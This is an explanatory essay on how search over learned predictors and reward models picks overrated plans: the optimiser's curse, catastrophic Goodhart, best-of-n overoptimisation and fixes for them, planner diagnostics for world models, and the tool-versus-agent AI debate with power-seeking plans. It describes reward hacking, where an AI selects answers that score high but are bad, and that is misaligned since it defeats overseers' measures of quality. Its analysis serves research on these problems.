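Most predictors are much less reliable than Lean. A planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted score tends to choose an overrated one, even if its predictor is right on average. The more plans the planner compares, the more overrated the chosen plan usually is.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each plan's predicted score is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest predicted score is on average about 3.5.

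That score is the sum of a true value and an error. Both follow the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the winning plan is worth only about 1.8. With a perfect predictor, the search would have found a plan worth 2.5.

If the errors and the true values have different spreads, σ_X and σ_V, the split depends on the reliability of the scores:

λ = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

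A plan that scores P above the mean has a true value that is, on average, λP above the mean. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the average overestimate for the highest-scoring of N plans as σ_X × √(1 − λ) × m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. With σ_X = 1, λ = ½ and 100 plans, the overestimate is 1 × 0.71 × 2.5, or about 1.8.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options, using estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen option's true value fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The average shortfall was 0.54 when the true values were 1 apart and 0.07 when they were 3 apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which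 replaced the original paper's 0.22 with 0.54.

The option with the highest predicted score can still be the right choice even if it turns out worse than predicted. If every prediction is equally uncertain, correcting the scores shrinks them all in the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments: the loss from a bad choice depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimate. The estimate matters when someone must decide whether to act at all. In the example above, a firm that spends 3 on a plan with a predicted return of 3.5 would lose 1.2 on average.

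The ranking can change when some predictions are less certain than others. Suppose true values again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A familiar plan has a predicted score of 3, with a typical error of 0.5, so λ is 0.8 and the plan is worth 2.4 on average. An unusual plan has a predicted score of 3.5, with a typical error of 2, so λ is 0.2 and the plan is worth 0.7 on average. A planner that ranks plans by raw score picks the unusual one.

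Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction. It requires an estimate of how widely true values vary, and commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is often unclear where to get one. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) avoids the need for this estimate by subtracting from each score an amount that depends only on how noisy that score is, though the builder still has to know the noise level.

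### Rare large errors

With normally distributed errors, more search keeps helping, although slowly. A predictor that is more accurate on average can do much worse. Suppose it is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000 but gives the other a score of 10 when its true value is 0, the same as an average plan. Its mean squared error is 0.1, a tenth of the noisy predictor's, so it would look far better in a test on random plans.

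| Plans compared | Winner's true value, noisy predictor | Winner's true value, mostly exact predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The planner picks an overrated plan whenever the pool contains one. The chance that it does is about 10% with 100 plans, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000.

The same thing happens with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values become rare only slowly as they get larger. If value and error are both normal with standard deviation 1, a plan with a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have a value of 5 and an error of 5 as a value of 0 and an error of 10. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for both high value and large error. If the probability of a large error x is instead proportional to 1/x³, a value of 0 with an error of 10 becomes about 34,000 times as likely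 as a value of 5 with an error of 5, so a very high score almost always comes from a very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold for accepting a plan rises, the average true value of the plans that score above it eventually falls back to that of a random plan. If errors have tails about as light as the normal distribution's, that average rises without limit, as long as there is no limit on how good a plan can be.

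A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same result, thought the independence assumption was implausible. Errors usually depend on what kind of plan the scorer is judging. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but badly misjudge one written to manipulate its reader. Kwa and colleagues also say the assumption does not seem to hold in practice. Without independence, hard selection can produce a plan worse than a random one.

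In a test for heavy tails, two small reward models mostly gave scores close to a normal distribution. A direct search for text that the larger model would overrate reached a score of only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for a chatbot's answers. These results are mildly reassuring about those models, but the main sample had 16,000 answers, too few to reveal errors that occur once in a million.

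### When drawing more answers makes results worse

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described the same problem in language models and called it overoptimisation. They found that training a model to score well on an imperfect reward model improved its true performance at first, then reduced it once the model had moved too far from its starting point.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when best-of-n sampling declines in this way. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's answers. Since best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as probable, the mean squared error over the chosen answers is at most nε², and their typical error is at most ε√n. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with a good way of answering is then at most about:

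C/n + ε√n

The bound leaves out constants and logarithms. C is larger when the generator rarely produces good answers. The first term shrinks as coverage improves, while the second grows as the search finds more of the scorer's errors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the sum is 0.11 for 100 answers, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.10 for 10,000. At a million answers it reaches 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

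The bound is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which the loss does grow roughly as ε√n. Best-of-n's performance also declined as n grew in their experiments on school mathematics. A builder usually can't calculate the best n in advance, because it depends on C and ε and can differ from one question to the next. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges answers by how often they win a comparison instead of by average reward. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n does better by that standard, but too large an n can still ruin its results.

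For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have scores with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and wrong ones have μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong ones catch up when:

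n = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²))

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score after about 270,000 samples. At 1.3 this takes about 260 samples, and at 1.5 about seven. Beyond this point more samples favour the wrong answers, and the success rate eventually falls towards zero. With an accept-or-reject verifier, the success rate would level off.

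Yano and colleagues checked real scores for 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the conditions for a decline appear to be common.

### Searching a learned predictor

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has conjectured that searching over a learned model returns either a familiar action or nonsense. The model predicts well only for situations and actions like those in its training data, so if an unfamiliar action gets the best score, that score is probably an error. He offered this as a possible explanation for why learning systems that search with a model often ended up performing worse than those that don't, given enough data. He also thought that search works much better with an accurate model.

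When someone asked how people avoid nonsense actions, Shah suggested several possibilities, including that people consider only actions whose consequences they understand.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the conjecture. In the MuZero experiments, a very large search lowered the median score with the learned model but raised it slightly with an exact simulator. However, robot planners with learned predictors find useful new plans. *FlexiWorld* (Ren, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned policy's own plan with one found by searching for small changes to it. On the block-pushing task, searching turned 183 failures into successes and 69 successes into failures, out of 1,200 trials.

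They also tested a much wider search, with changes four times the usual size, in a task where an agent moves between two rooms. At least one candidate would have succeeded in 1,775 of 1,800 trials, but the chosen plan succeeded in only 878, so nearly all the failures came from choosing the wrong candidate. The policy's own plan was always among the candidates, and in 667 trials the search rejected it even though it would have worked. In 605 of those trials, the agent hit a wall.

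Much of the problem came from commands the agent could not carry out. On average, about 20% of the numbers in the chosen plans were outside its range. The environment cut them back to the limit, but the predictor had scored the original commands. In one trial, the search improved the predicted score, but the agent never got closer than 57 pixels to the goal and needed to get within 16.

Ren and colleagues then cut the commands back before scoring them in every round of search. With one chance to replan, success rose from 78.1% to 94.4% for goals 75 actions away and from 69.3% to 90.9% for goals 100 actions away. This was a deliberate stress test, and with the usual smaller changes the planner succeeded 96.6% of the time. The test still shows that a wide search can exploit a simple mismatch between the predictor and the real system, and that the mismatch can be easy to repair once someone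 finds it.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues against taking the maximum over all plans, even in principle. If the scorer would mistakenly give some plan an enormous score, a search over every plan will find it. To avoid this, the scorer would have to be accurate on every possible plan, including the most misleading ones, which is far harder than scoring ordinary plans accurately.

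One commenter, who agreed with Turner, attributed the flaw to the planner predicting what would happen if it carried out a certain plan, but not what would happen if it chose plans by a certain method. If it did both, it would predict that picking the highest-scoring of all possible plans leads to one that its own scorer wrongly rates highly, and it would choose another method.

This correction helps only if the planner has some information about its own errors. In the comments on the optimiser's curse, one reader similarly objected that corrected estimates can also be wrong. No real planner searches every plan, and a planner that draws 100 candidates will seldom draw one with a fault that affects one plan in a million. Turner's argument is strongest for planners that search very widely or use the scores to steer towards higher-scoring plans. It does not apply when the predictor and scorer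 are exact.

### Lowering uncertain scores

A planner can average the scores of k separately trained predictors, called an ensemble. This multiplies the variance of the error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, where ρ is the correlation between the predictors' errors. In the example with 100 plans and a noisy predictor, the winning plan was worth 1.8. Averaging five predictors raises this to 2.3 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.0 if ρ is 0.5. Using one predictor on 500 plans takes about as much computing and gives 2.1, so when errors are correlated, it can be better to score more plans than to average more predictors.

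Ensembles are more useful against rare large errors. A pessimistic planner uses the lowest score that any predictor gives a plan, or subtracts a penalty when the predictors disagree. Suppose two predictors score most plans exactly, but each independently overrates one plan in 1,000. Both then overrate the same plan only about once in a million, so a pool of 10,000 plans has about a 1% chance of containing such a plan. But predictors trained on the same data may share errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, which is selecting bad answers that have high scores, and that running several reward models takes a lot of compute. A pessimistic planner also rejects good plans just because they are unfamiliar.

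Huang and colleagues get a form of pessimism from a single scorer by limiting how much a high score can raise an answer's probability:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(score − t, 0) equals a chosen number β.
3. Choose an answer at random, with probability proportional to its score minus t, and never choose one that scores below t.

Suppose 90% of answers score 0.2, 9% score 0.6 and 1% score 1. With β = 0.014, the threshold is 0.5. The method chooses an answer that scored 1 in 36% of cases and one that scored 0.6 in the other 64%, while picking the best of 1,000 would almost always give an answer that scored 1. Choosing fewer top-scoring answers helps if their scores are mistakes, but lowers quality somewhat if the scores are correct.

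For any fixed β, the method's guarantee does not get worse as n grows. With the right β, its loss is of order ε, while best-of-n's lowest loss is of order ε^(2/3), which is ten times larger when ε is 0.001. But the right β depends on C and ε, which the builder may not know. The method also needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach its lower loss, compared with ε^(−2/3) for best-of-n, or about 1,000 instead of 100 when ε is 0.001.

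### Staying near known behaviour

The planner can also consider only plans similar to those the predictor has seen. In Ren and colleagues' tests, reducing the size of the changes from 0.9 to the usual 0.2 raised success from 58.1% to 68.9% on block pushing and from 82.1% to 96.6% on the two-room task. But the planner then can't find good plans that differ greatly from the familiar ones.

Developers often penalise a language model's KL divergence from the original model during training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if errors in the score have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score. The divergence is less than 0.0002 nats, because the model behaves as before in nearly every case. With light-tailed errors, a divergence this small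 could raise the average score only slightly.

A quantiliser limits the change differently, by choosing at random from the top-scoring share q of the generator's plans. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the generator. If the generator's plans cause serious damage one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes it at most one time in 10,000, whatever errors the predictor makes. This guarantee is of little use if the generator's ordinary plans are already dangerous.

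With the mostly exact predictor, the top 1% of plans consists of the overrated 0.1% and the best 0.9% of the others. A quantiliser with q = 1% therefore picks an overrated plan 10% of the time. Its choice is worth about 2.4 on average, however many plans it draws from, while the best of 10,000 was worth nothing. But with q = 0.1%, nearly every choice would be an overrated plan, so the builder needs some idea of how common the faults are before choosing q. With an exact predictor, the quantiliser with q = 1% would get 2.7, and picking the best of 10,000 would get 3.9.

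### Stopping early and retraining

A planner can also stop searching before the predictor's errors dominate its choice. Yano and colleagues' rule does this without being told which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, it fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule calculates how many samples it should take for the wrong answers to catch up in score, and stops once it has passed that number.

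They report results for a reward model with which accuracy often fell as more samples were drawn. In those cases, the rule gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising with more samples, stopping early didn't improve accuracy and could in principle reduce it. The rule can also fail if the scores don't form two groups, or if the higher-scoring group contains the wrong answers.

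The remaining option is to correct the predictor by running the plans that the search selects, adding the results to the training data and searching again. This produces data on the plans that the predictor overrates, which a random sample would rarely include. But it can take many rounds, because each one may correct only the faults that the last search found. Suppose the mostly exact predictor has ten equally common kinds of fault and each round removes one. After five rounds, a pool of 10,000 plans would still contain an overrated plan more than 99% of the time.

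Each round of retraining also requires carrying out plans that are likely to fail, which does little harm in a simulator but can be expensive or dangerous with a real robot. Retraining can't correct a mistake that the recorded outcomes don't reveal, such as taking a fake diamond for a real one when it looks real to every camera.

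## Finding out which part limits a planner

A planner that fails half its trials may have a bad predictor, a misleading scorer, too small a search, poor candidates or too short a horizon, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Builders often respond by training a better predictor, which is expensive and would have helped little in several recent tests. It is cheaper to replace one part at a time with a perfect or much stronger version and measure how much the success rate rises.

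### Five tests

The tests require carrying out a plan, returning to the same starting point and trying another, so in robotics they usually require a simulator. For language models, a set of problems with known answers serves the same purpose.

1. Carry out every candidate in the pool, including the ones the planner rejected. This measures coverage and shows how often the planner passes over a good plan. Do it for the first round of search as well as the last.
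2. Replace the predictor with the true dynamics, so that the scorer rates what each candidate would really lead to. Prediction errors can't cause the failures that remain.
3. Replace the scorer and keep the predictor. The best substitute measures how many steps remain to the goal.
4. Enlarge the search budget at least fourfold.
5. Switch replanning off and on, with the same total number of candidates each time.

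The second test has two versions. Rescoring the candidates with real outcomes after the search has finished tests only the final choice. Using the true dynamics throughout the search also tests whether prediction errors led the search to the wrong candidates.

Each comparison should use the same starting positions and goals. If two planners each attempt a different set of 50 trials and succeed in about half, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If both attempt the same 50 trials, the builder can instead count the trials where each planner succeeds and the other fails, which usually reveals smaller differences.

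The builder should also remove trials that start out solved. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of randomly drawn trials on a common cube-moving task started this way. Setting every object's position may not fully restore a simulator's earlier state. In Push-T, it does not reset the physics engine's record of contacts, so You, Tao and colleagues restarted the simulator and replayed all the earlier actions.

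### When an exact predictor barely helps

Gao and colleagues ran the second test on LeWM, over 600 trials per task. Using the true dynamics raised success by about ten points on the cube task but lowered it slightly in Two-Room, where an agent has to pass through a doorway. The drop is small enough to be chance. In most of the remaining cube failures and 86 of the 87 in Two-Room, neither of the two pools of plans recorded during the trial contained one that reached the goal. They attributed these failures to the search.

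Their planner, IMWM, keeps LeWM's predictor and adds a network trained on demonstrations to recognise which action sequences suit which pairs of start and goal images. It uses this network in three ways:

- It looks through 3,000 recorded action sequences for the one whose start and goal best match the current ones, and draws the first candidates around it.
- It adds the network's rating of each candidate to the usual score, the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal image in compressed form.
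- Before planning, it checks whether the retrieved recordings get clearly better ratings than random actions. If they don't, it switches off both additions.

The check matters on Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target. Starting from recordings there, with the usual score, cut success from 83.2% to 64.8%. On the other two tasks, both additions helped:

| First candidates drawn around | Scorer | Two-Room | Cube |
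|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | Distance | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| No movement | Distance and learned rating | 98.8% | 76.8% |
| A recording | Distance | 98.2% | 88.3% |
| A recording | Distance and learned rating | 99.2% | 94.7% |

### Was the search really at fault?

The second row of the table is evidence against that conclusion. In Two-Room, changing only the scorer produced nearly all of the gain, with the same number of candidates and the same starting distribution. The planner could therefore find good plans when it had a better score.

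Bad ranking in the early rounds of a search can also leave the last round with no good plans. Suppose the generator's first 300 candidates include 5 that reach the goal, but the scorer ranks 30 that head for a far corner above them. The next round's candidates end nearer the corner, and by the last round none reach the goal.

The recorded pools fit this explanation. When a pool contained any successful plan, about 93% to 95% of its plans succeeded. A first round of random sequences would rarely have such a high success rate, so the pools probably come from late in the search, after it had narrowed to one region.

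You et al. ran a more direct test using LeWM with the same search settings. They placed the agent at 1,882 positions in Two-Room and calculated the score at each. The score ranked positions correctly close to the goal, but farther away it had false low points, where positions scored better than their surroundings. In every failed trial, the agent got stuck in one region far from the goal.

Their replacement scorer takes 5,000 training images, links those that are close neighbours in compressed form, and measures the distance to the goal along the links. This is like measuring a journey by road instead of in a straight line. They tested both scorers with the learned predictor and with the true dynamics, on the same 100 trials per setting:

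| Task and distance to the goal | Old scorer, learned predictor | Old scorer, true dynamics | New scorer, learned predictor | New scorer, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 75 steps | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |

With the new scorer and true dynamics, the planner also solved every Two-Room trial at 25 and 50 steps. The sampler and budget had not changed, so the "search failures" in Two-Room most likely came from the scorer. With the old scorer, the planner did slightly worse at all three distances when it used the true dynamics, possibly because prediction errors had sometimes moved the search out of a false low point.

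More searching barely helped the old scorer. Four times as many candidates raised its success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. On the cube task at 100 steps, it succeeded in about 35% of trials. If every trial had the same chance of success and the failures came from bad luck in independent draws, four times as many draws would have raised success to 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%. Gao and colleagues found that going from 30 rounds to 60 changed the old scorer's success rate by no more than two percentage points in the three settings they tried.

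The cause of the cube failures is less clear. Even with both replacements, about a quarter of trials failed. You et al. suggest that the new scorer still confuses a gripper holding the cube with one a few millimetres away, because the two images look similar. Gao et al.'s recordings raised cube success by 22 points without any change to the scorer, so better proposals probably matter too. But a recording could also help by starting the search in a region where the old score is reliable. Carrying out the first-round candidates would help separate these explanations.

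The cube results also show why a builder should test replacements in pairs. Using the true dynamics added 7 points with the old scorer and 24 with the new one, so someone who replaced only the predictor would have badly underestimated how much improving it could help.

Both studies cover a few simple simulated tasks. Gao and colleagues tried the true dynamics on two tasks, with one scorer and one search budget, and You and colleagues tried them with a single random seed.

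### Changing only the scorer

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) is a study of Two-Room that centres on the third test. The planner, which used a retrained copy of LeWM, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

Singh first checked the predictor. At 75 steps ahead, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. The scorer was much worse. The compressed distance between two positions rose with their true distance up to about 80 units, then levelled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120 units. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

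The compressed image already contained the information needed to score plans better. A linear formula could recover the agent's position from it with an average error of 1.7 units. Scoring plans by the distance between recovered positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%.

For the second replacement score, Singh trained a small network on pairs of recorded images to predict how many steps apart they were. Success rose further, to 98%, with 37 trials changing from failure to success and one from success to failure. The network estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the position formula did, but its predictions partly accounted for the wall. For positions equally far apart in a straight line, it predicted 24% more steps when the wall lay between them.

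The ranking reversed on the weights that LeWM's developers released. The position formula raised success from 14% to 70%, while the step-counting network reached only 34%. An earlier version of the network, trained only on real images, made errors 74% larger on predicted outcomes, which are what it has to rate during planning, than on real images. Adding predicted outcomes to its training cut that gap to 11%, but the network reached only 34% success even with this correction. A builder should therefore test a new scorer on the predictor's outputs.

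Singh ran 50 trials per setting in Two-Room, a very simple environment, with one training run for each version of the model. The result is strong evidence about Two-Room but weak evidence about robots that have to handle objects.

### Why accurate predictors can plan badly

Singh also compared four versions of LeWM on the distant goals, all with the original scorer. The prediction error is for one step ahead, as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The last column is the rank correlation between the score and the true distance, where 1 means the score ranks every pair of positions correctly.

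| Version | Prediction error | Success | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's run 2 | 0.829 | 80% | 0.87 |
| Singh's run 0 | not given | 66% | 0.85 |
| Singh's main run | 0.116 | 26% | 0.45 |
| Original developers' release | 0.410 | 14% | 0.42 |

The least accurate predictor made the best planner, and the most accurate was among the worst. But the main run was more accurate than the developers' release and also planned better, so Singh overstates the pattern in saying that success ran in exactly the opposite order to accuracy. Success follows the quality of the score exactly, but there were only four versions, and the two good ones were also trained differently from the other two. In an earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), Singh found that accuracy predicted success on nearby goals, but on distant goals the two most accurate of three versions did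 worse than random actions.

With the step-counting scorer, the main run reached 98%, higher than any version had reached with the original scorer. The original scorer may therefore have obscured the benefit of accuracy.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which one term was removed from LeWM's training. The term keeps different images apart in compressed form. Removing it cut prediction error by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success fell on every task. If nearly all images compress to the same point, that point is easy to predict, but the planner can't use the prediction to tell outcomes apart.

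They also separated the prediction error into a part that is the same for every candidate and a part that differs between candidates. An equal error in every predicted outcome can change the candidates' ranking, although an equal error in every score would not. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and two plans would end at 3 and −4, so the first is closer. If the predictor places every outcome one unit too far to the right, the plans appear to end at 4 and −3, and the planner picks the second.

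Correcting the smaller part of the error sometimes helps a planner more than correcting the larger part. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of four predictors and four tasks. In six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part improved the planner's ranking and its choice of top candidates more than correcting only the shared part. A separate study of LeWM found the opposite on two tasks, so a builder has to measure which correction helps.

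A real improvement in these measurements may not make the planner more successful. One training method reduced the error in predicted differences between actions by 8.4% on Reacher, but success changed by −2.3 points, with an uncertainty range from −8.1 to 3.5.

### How much comes from search and replanning

A planner with bad scoring can still have a high success rate if it searches widely and replans often. Zhang and Li varied search width and replanning for JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, two predictors that share an image encoder. Replanning meant searching again after each of the six blocks of movements in a trial.

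| Search | Candidates per trial | PointMaze, JEPA-WM | PointMaze, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-WM | Push-T, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one plan | 320 | 61.8% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Small, replanning | 1,920 | 89.6% | 82.6% | 36.1% | 41.0% |
| Large, one plan | 9,000 | 77.1% | 75.0% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| Large, replanning | 54,000 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 68.1% | 68.8% |

In PointMaze, replanning with 1,920 candidates beat a single plan chosen with 9,000, so the new observations must have helped. On Push-T, replanning with the small search nearly tripled JEPA-WM's success, but it also used six times as many candidates as the single plan. When Zhang and Li gave a single plan the same 1,920 candidates, it succeeded 48.6% of the time, compared with 36.1% for replanning, so the apparent benefit of replanning came from the extra search.

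They also executed candidate plans from different rounds. In JEPA-WM's small search, the first 64 random candidates included a successful one in 79.9% of PointMaze trials but only 4.2% of Push-T trials. By the last round, these shares had risen to 90.3% and 26.4%. Much of the search's success in finding good Push-T plans therefore depended on the scorer.

After the large search, the scorer's final choice hardly mattered. The top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% of JEPA-WM's PointMaze trials, and a random candidate from the same pool succeeded in 76.9%. On Push-T, both figures were 66.7%. The scorer was still necessary, because its earlier choices had produced those pools.

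A scorer can also rank a fixed pool of plans better and yet make the planner worse. Zhang and Li trained a scorer, much like Singh's, to predict how many frames apart two PointMaze images were. On fixed pools, it halved the average gap between the chosen plan and the best one. But successes fell from 33 to 28 out of 48 when it chose from the planner's own candidates, and to 21 when it was used throughout the search. This is probably because the gap took into account the ball's velocity as well as its position, while the test of success counted only position. A builder should judge a new scorer by running the whole planner with it.

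These results come from two predictors tested in simulation, with 144 trials per setting in the main comparison. Zhang and Li examined only the pools from the start of each trial, so the results don't show whether the scorer becomes more reliable near the goal.

### When the goal is too far ahead

Sometimes a better predictor or more candidates won't help, because the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that used the real simulator and a score based on the true distances of a robot's hand and objects from their targets. Across 16 robot-arm tasks, the planner looked five steps ahead and succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. A planner using a learned predictor did almost as well at twenty steps, succeeding 40% of the time.

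Alrasheed and colleagues then tried several remedies with the learned predictor on complete tasks. Planning without new observations succeeded in 23% of trials, and replanning raised this to 30%. Looking as far ahead as the goal raised it to 47%, and supplying nearby subgoals raised it to 76%. The subgoals came from an expert's run of the same trial, so the 76% shows how much good subgoals help, not how well a planner would do if it had to find its own. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance at which a five-step search could rank actions reliably.

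A builder can check for this problem by moving the goals closer. If success rises sharply even when the planner uses the true dynamics, it needs a longer horizon, subgoals or a score that accounts for detours.

### From symptom to remedy

Several of these causes can be present at once, so it is worth repeating the tests after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The pool contains good plans but the planner picks another, and scoring real outcomes fixes the choice | Prediction errors | Train the predictor on plans that the search selects |
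| The pool contains good plans, but scoring real outcomes hardly improves the choice | A misleading scorer | Score progress, such as the number of steps remaining |
| Early rounds contain good plans but later rounds don't | A scorer or predictor that leads the search away from the goal | Run the search with the true dynamics, then with another scorer, to find out which |
| No round contains a good plan, but more candidates help | Too little search | Enlarge the budget or use larger units of action |
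| No round contains a good plan, and more candidates don't help | A generator that rarely or never proposes good plans | Start from demonstrations, learn proposals or widen the initial spread |
| Success falls with distance to the goal, even with the true dynamics | A short horizon, or a score that ignores detours | Add subgoals, look further ahead or learn a value function |
| Replanning helps even with the same total number of candidates | Errors that build up as the plan unfolds | Replan more often, and improve the predictor if errors can't be undone |
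| The top-scored candidate succeeds but the average of the best candidates fails | Averaging plans that don't combine well | Carry out the top-scored candidate |
| Prediction error falls but success doesn't rise | Another part is the limit, or the error measure misses what affects the choice | Test the scorer and measure how well the planner ranks real outcomes |

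## Judging whether a predictor could be made into a capable agent

Some researchers want to build AI that predicts but never acts, because they expect powerful agents to be dangerous. Anyone assessing such a proposal needs to know how much a user would have to add to turn the predictor into an agent. That depends on what limits any planner, above all the source of candidate plans and the search budget.

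### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity working on the risks of superintelligent AI for neglecting the difference between a tool that displays the best plan and an agent that carries it out. He illustrated the difference with Google Maps. Programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate calculating a plan from executing it, and Karnofsky thought most modern software allowed this separation. He expected a very intelligent tool to be extremely useful and saw no reason it would deceive anyone.

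Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could let it collect more for itself once its recommendations had proved reliable. Others expected teams racing for power to build agents anyway. He thought that anyone so reckless would ignore safety research too, and that the remedy was therefore security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

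A few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent, so calling a planner a tool is weak evidence of how capable an agent it would make.

Holden Karnofsky had sketched a tool AI's calculation as a loop that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected that no real planner can go through every action, and that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He gave the example of a Rubik's Cube: anyone can work out exactly what a series of turns will do, yet researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. He concluded that a tool able to find better plans than people can would have to do original research, and that its internal workings would look much like an agent's.

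He also doubted that the user could check the plan. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a protein to cure a disease, the user can't confirm unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. The user's approval adds little safety if they have to take the plan on trust.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will tend to turn tools into agents because agents are faster and learn better. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. Reviewing 10,000 plans a day at a minute each would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. The reviewers may also stop being useful. In chess contests where each team combined people and programs, wins came increasingly from exploiting the other team's human mistakes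 by about 2007.

Agents may learn better because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use computation. The essay gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is. A tool could also recommend an experiment, such as the randomised trial of the hospital's drug, and people could run it. In such cases the agent's advantage is mostly that it works faster and saves human labour.

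The economic half of the argument has held up well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that the leading AI companies were by then focusing on agents that could plan and act across almost all the tasks people do.

### When the plans themselves are dangerous

Leaving execution to a person helps only if the plans are safe to carry out. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the fictionalised Wentworth argues that most effective plans for hard tasks would be unsafe. Few plans in an exponentially large space work at all, and he expects most of those that do to involve acquiring resources and power, which help with almost any goal. Specifying human values takes far more information than specifying a plan that seeks power, so he concludes that most working plans conflict with those values.

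Each extra bit of information needed to specify a requirement roughly halves the share of plans that meet it. If requiring a plan to respect human values as well as succeed adds 20 bits, only about one working plan in a million is acceptable. Someone who read 100 working plans would almost certainly find none they should carry out. This danger exists even if the AI has no goals of its own, because a person carries out the plan.

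The calculation assumes that the generator is equally likely to propose any working plan, but real generators are more likely to propose some than others. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to propose plans that people would write down, and many of those stay within ordinary limits. Let s be the share of a generator's working plans that are acceptable. A careful user then needs about 1/(p × s) candidates, while a user who doesn't care about the harm needs only 1/p. If p is one in a thousand, the careless user needs 1,000 candidates. The careful user needs 2,000 if s is one half, and a billion if s is one in a million. So if Wentworth is right, it is much harder to use a predictor well than to use it recklessly.

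Training the generator on what people approve of should raise s, but it may instead teach the generator to propose harmful plans that look reasonable. The dialogue includes this possibility but doesn't resolve it.

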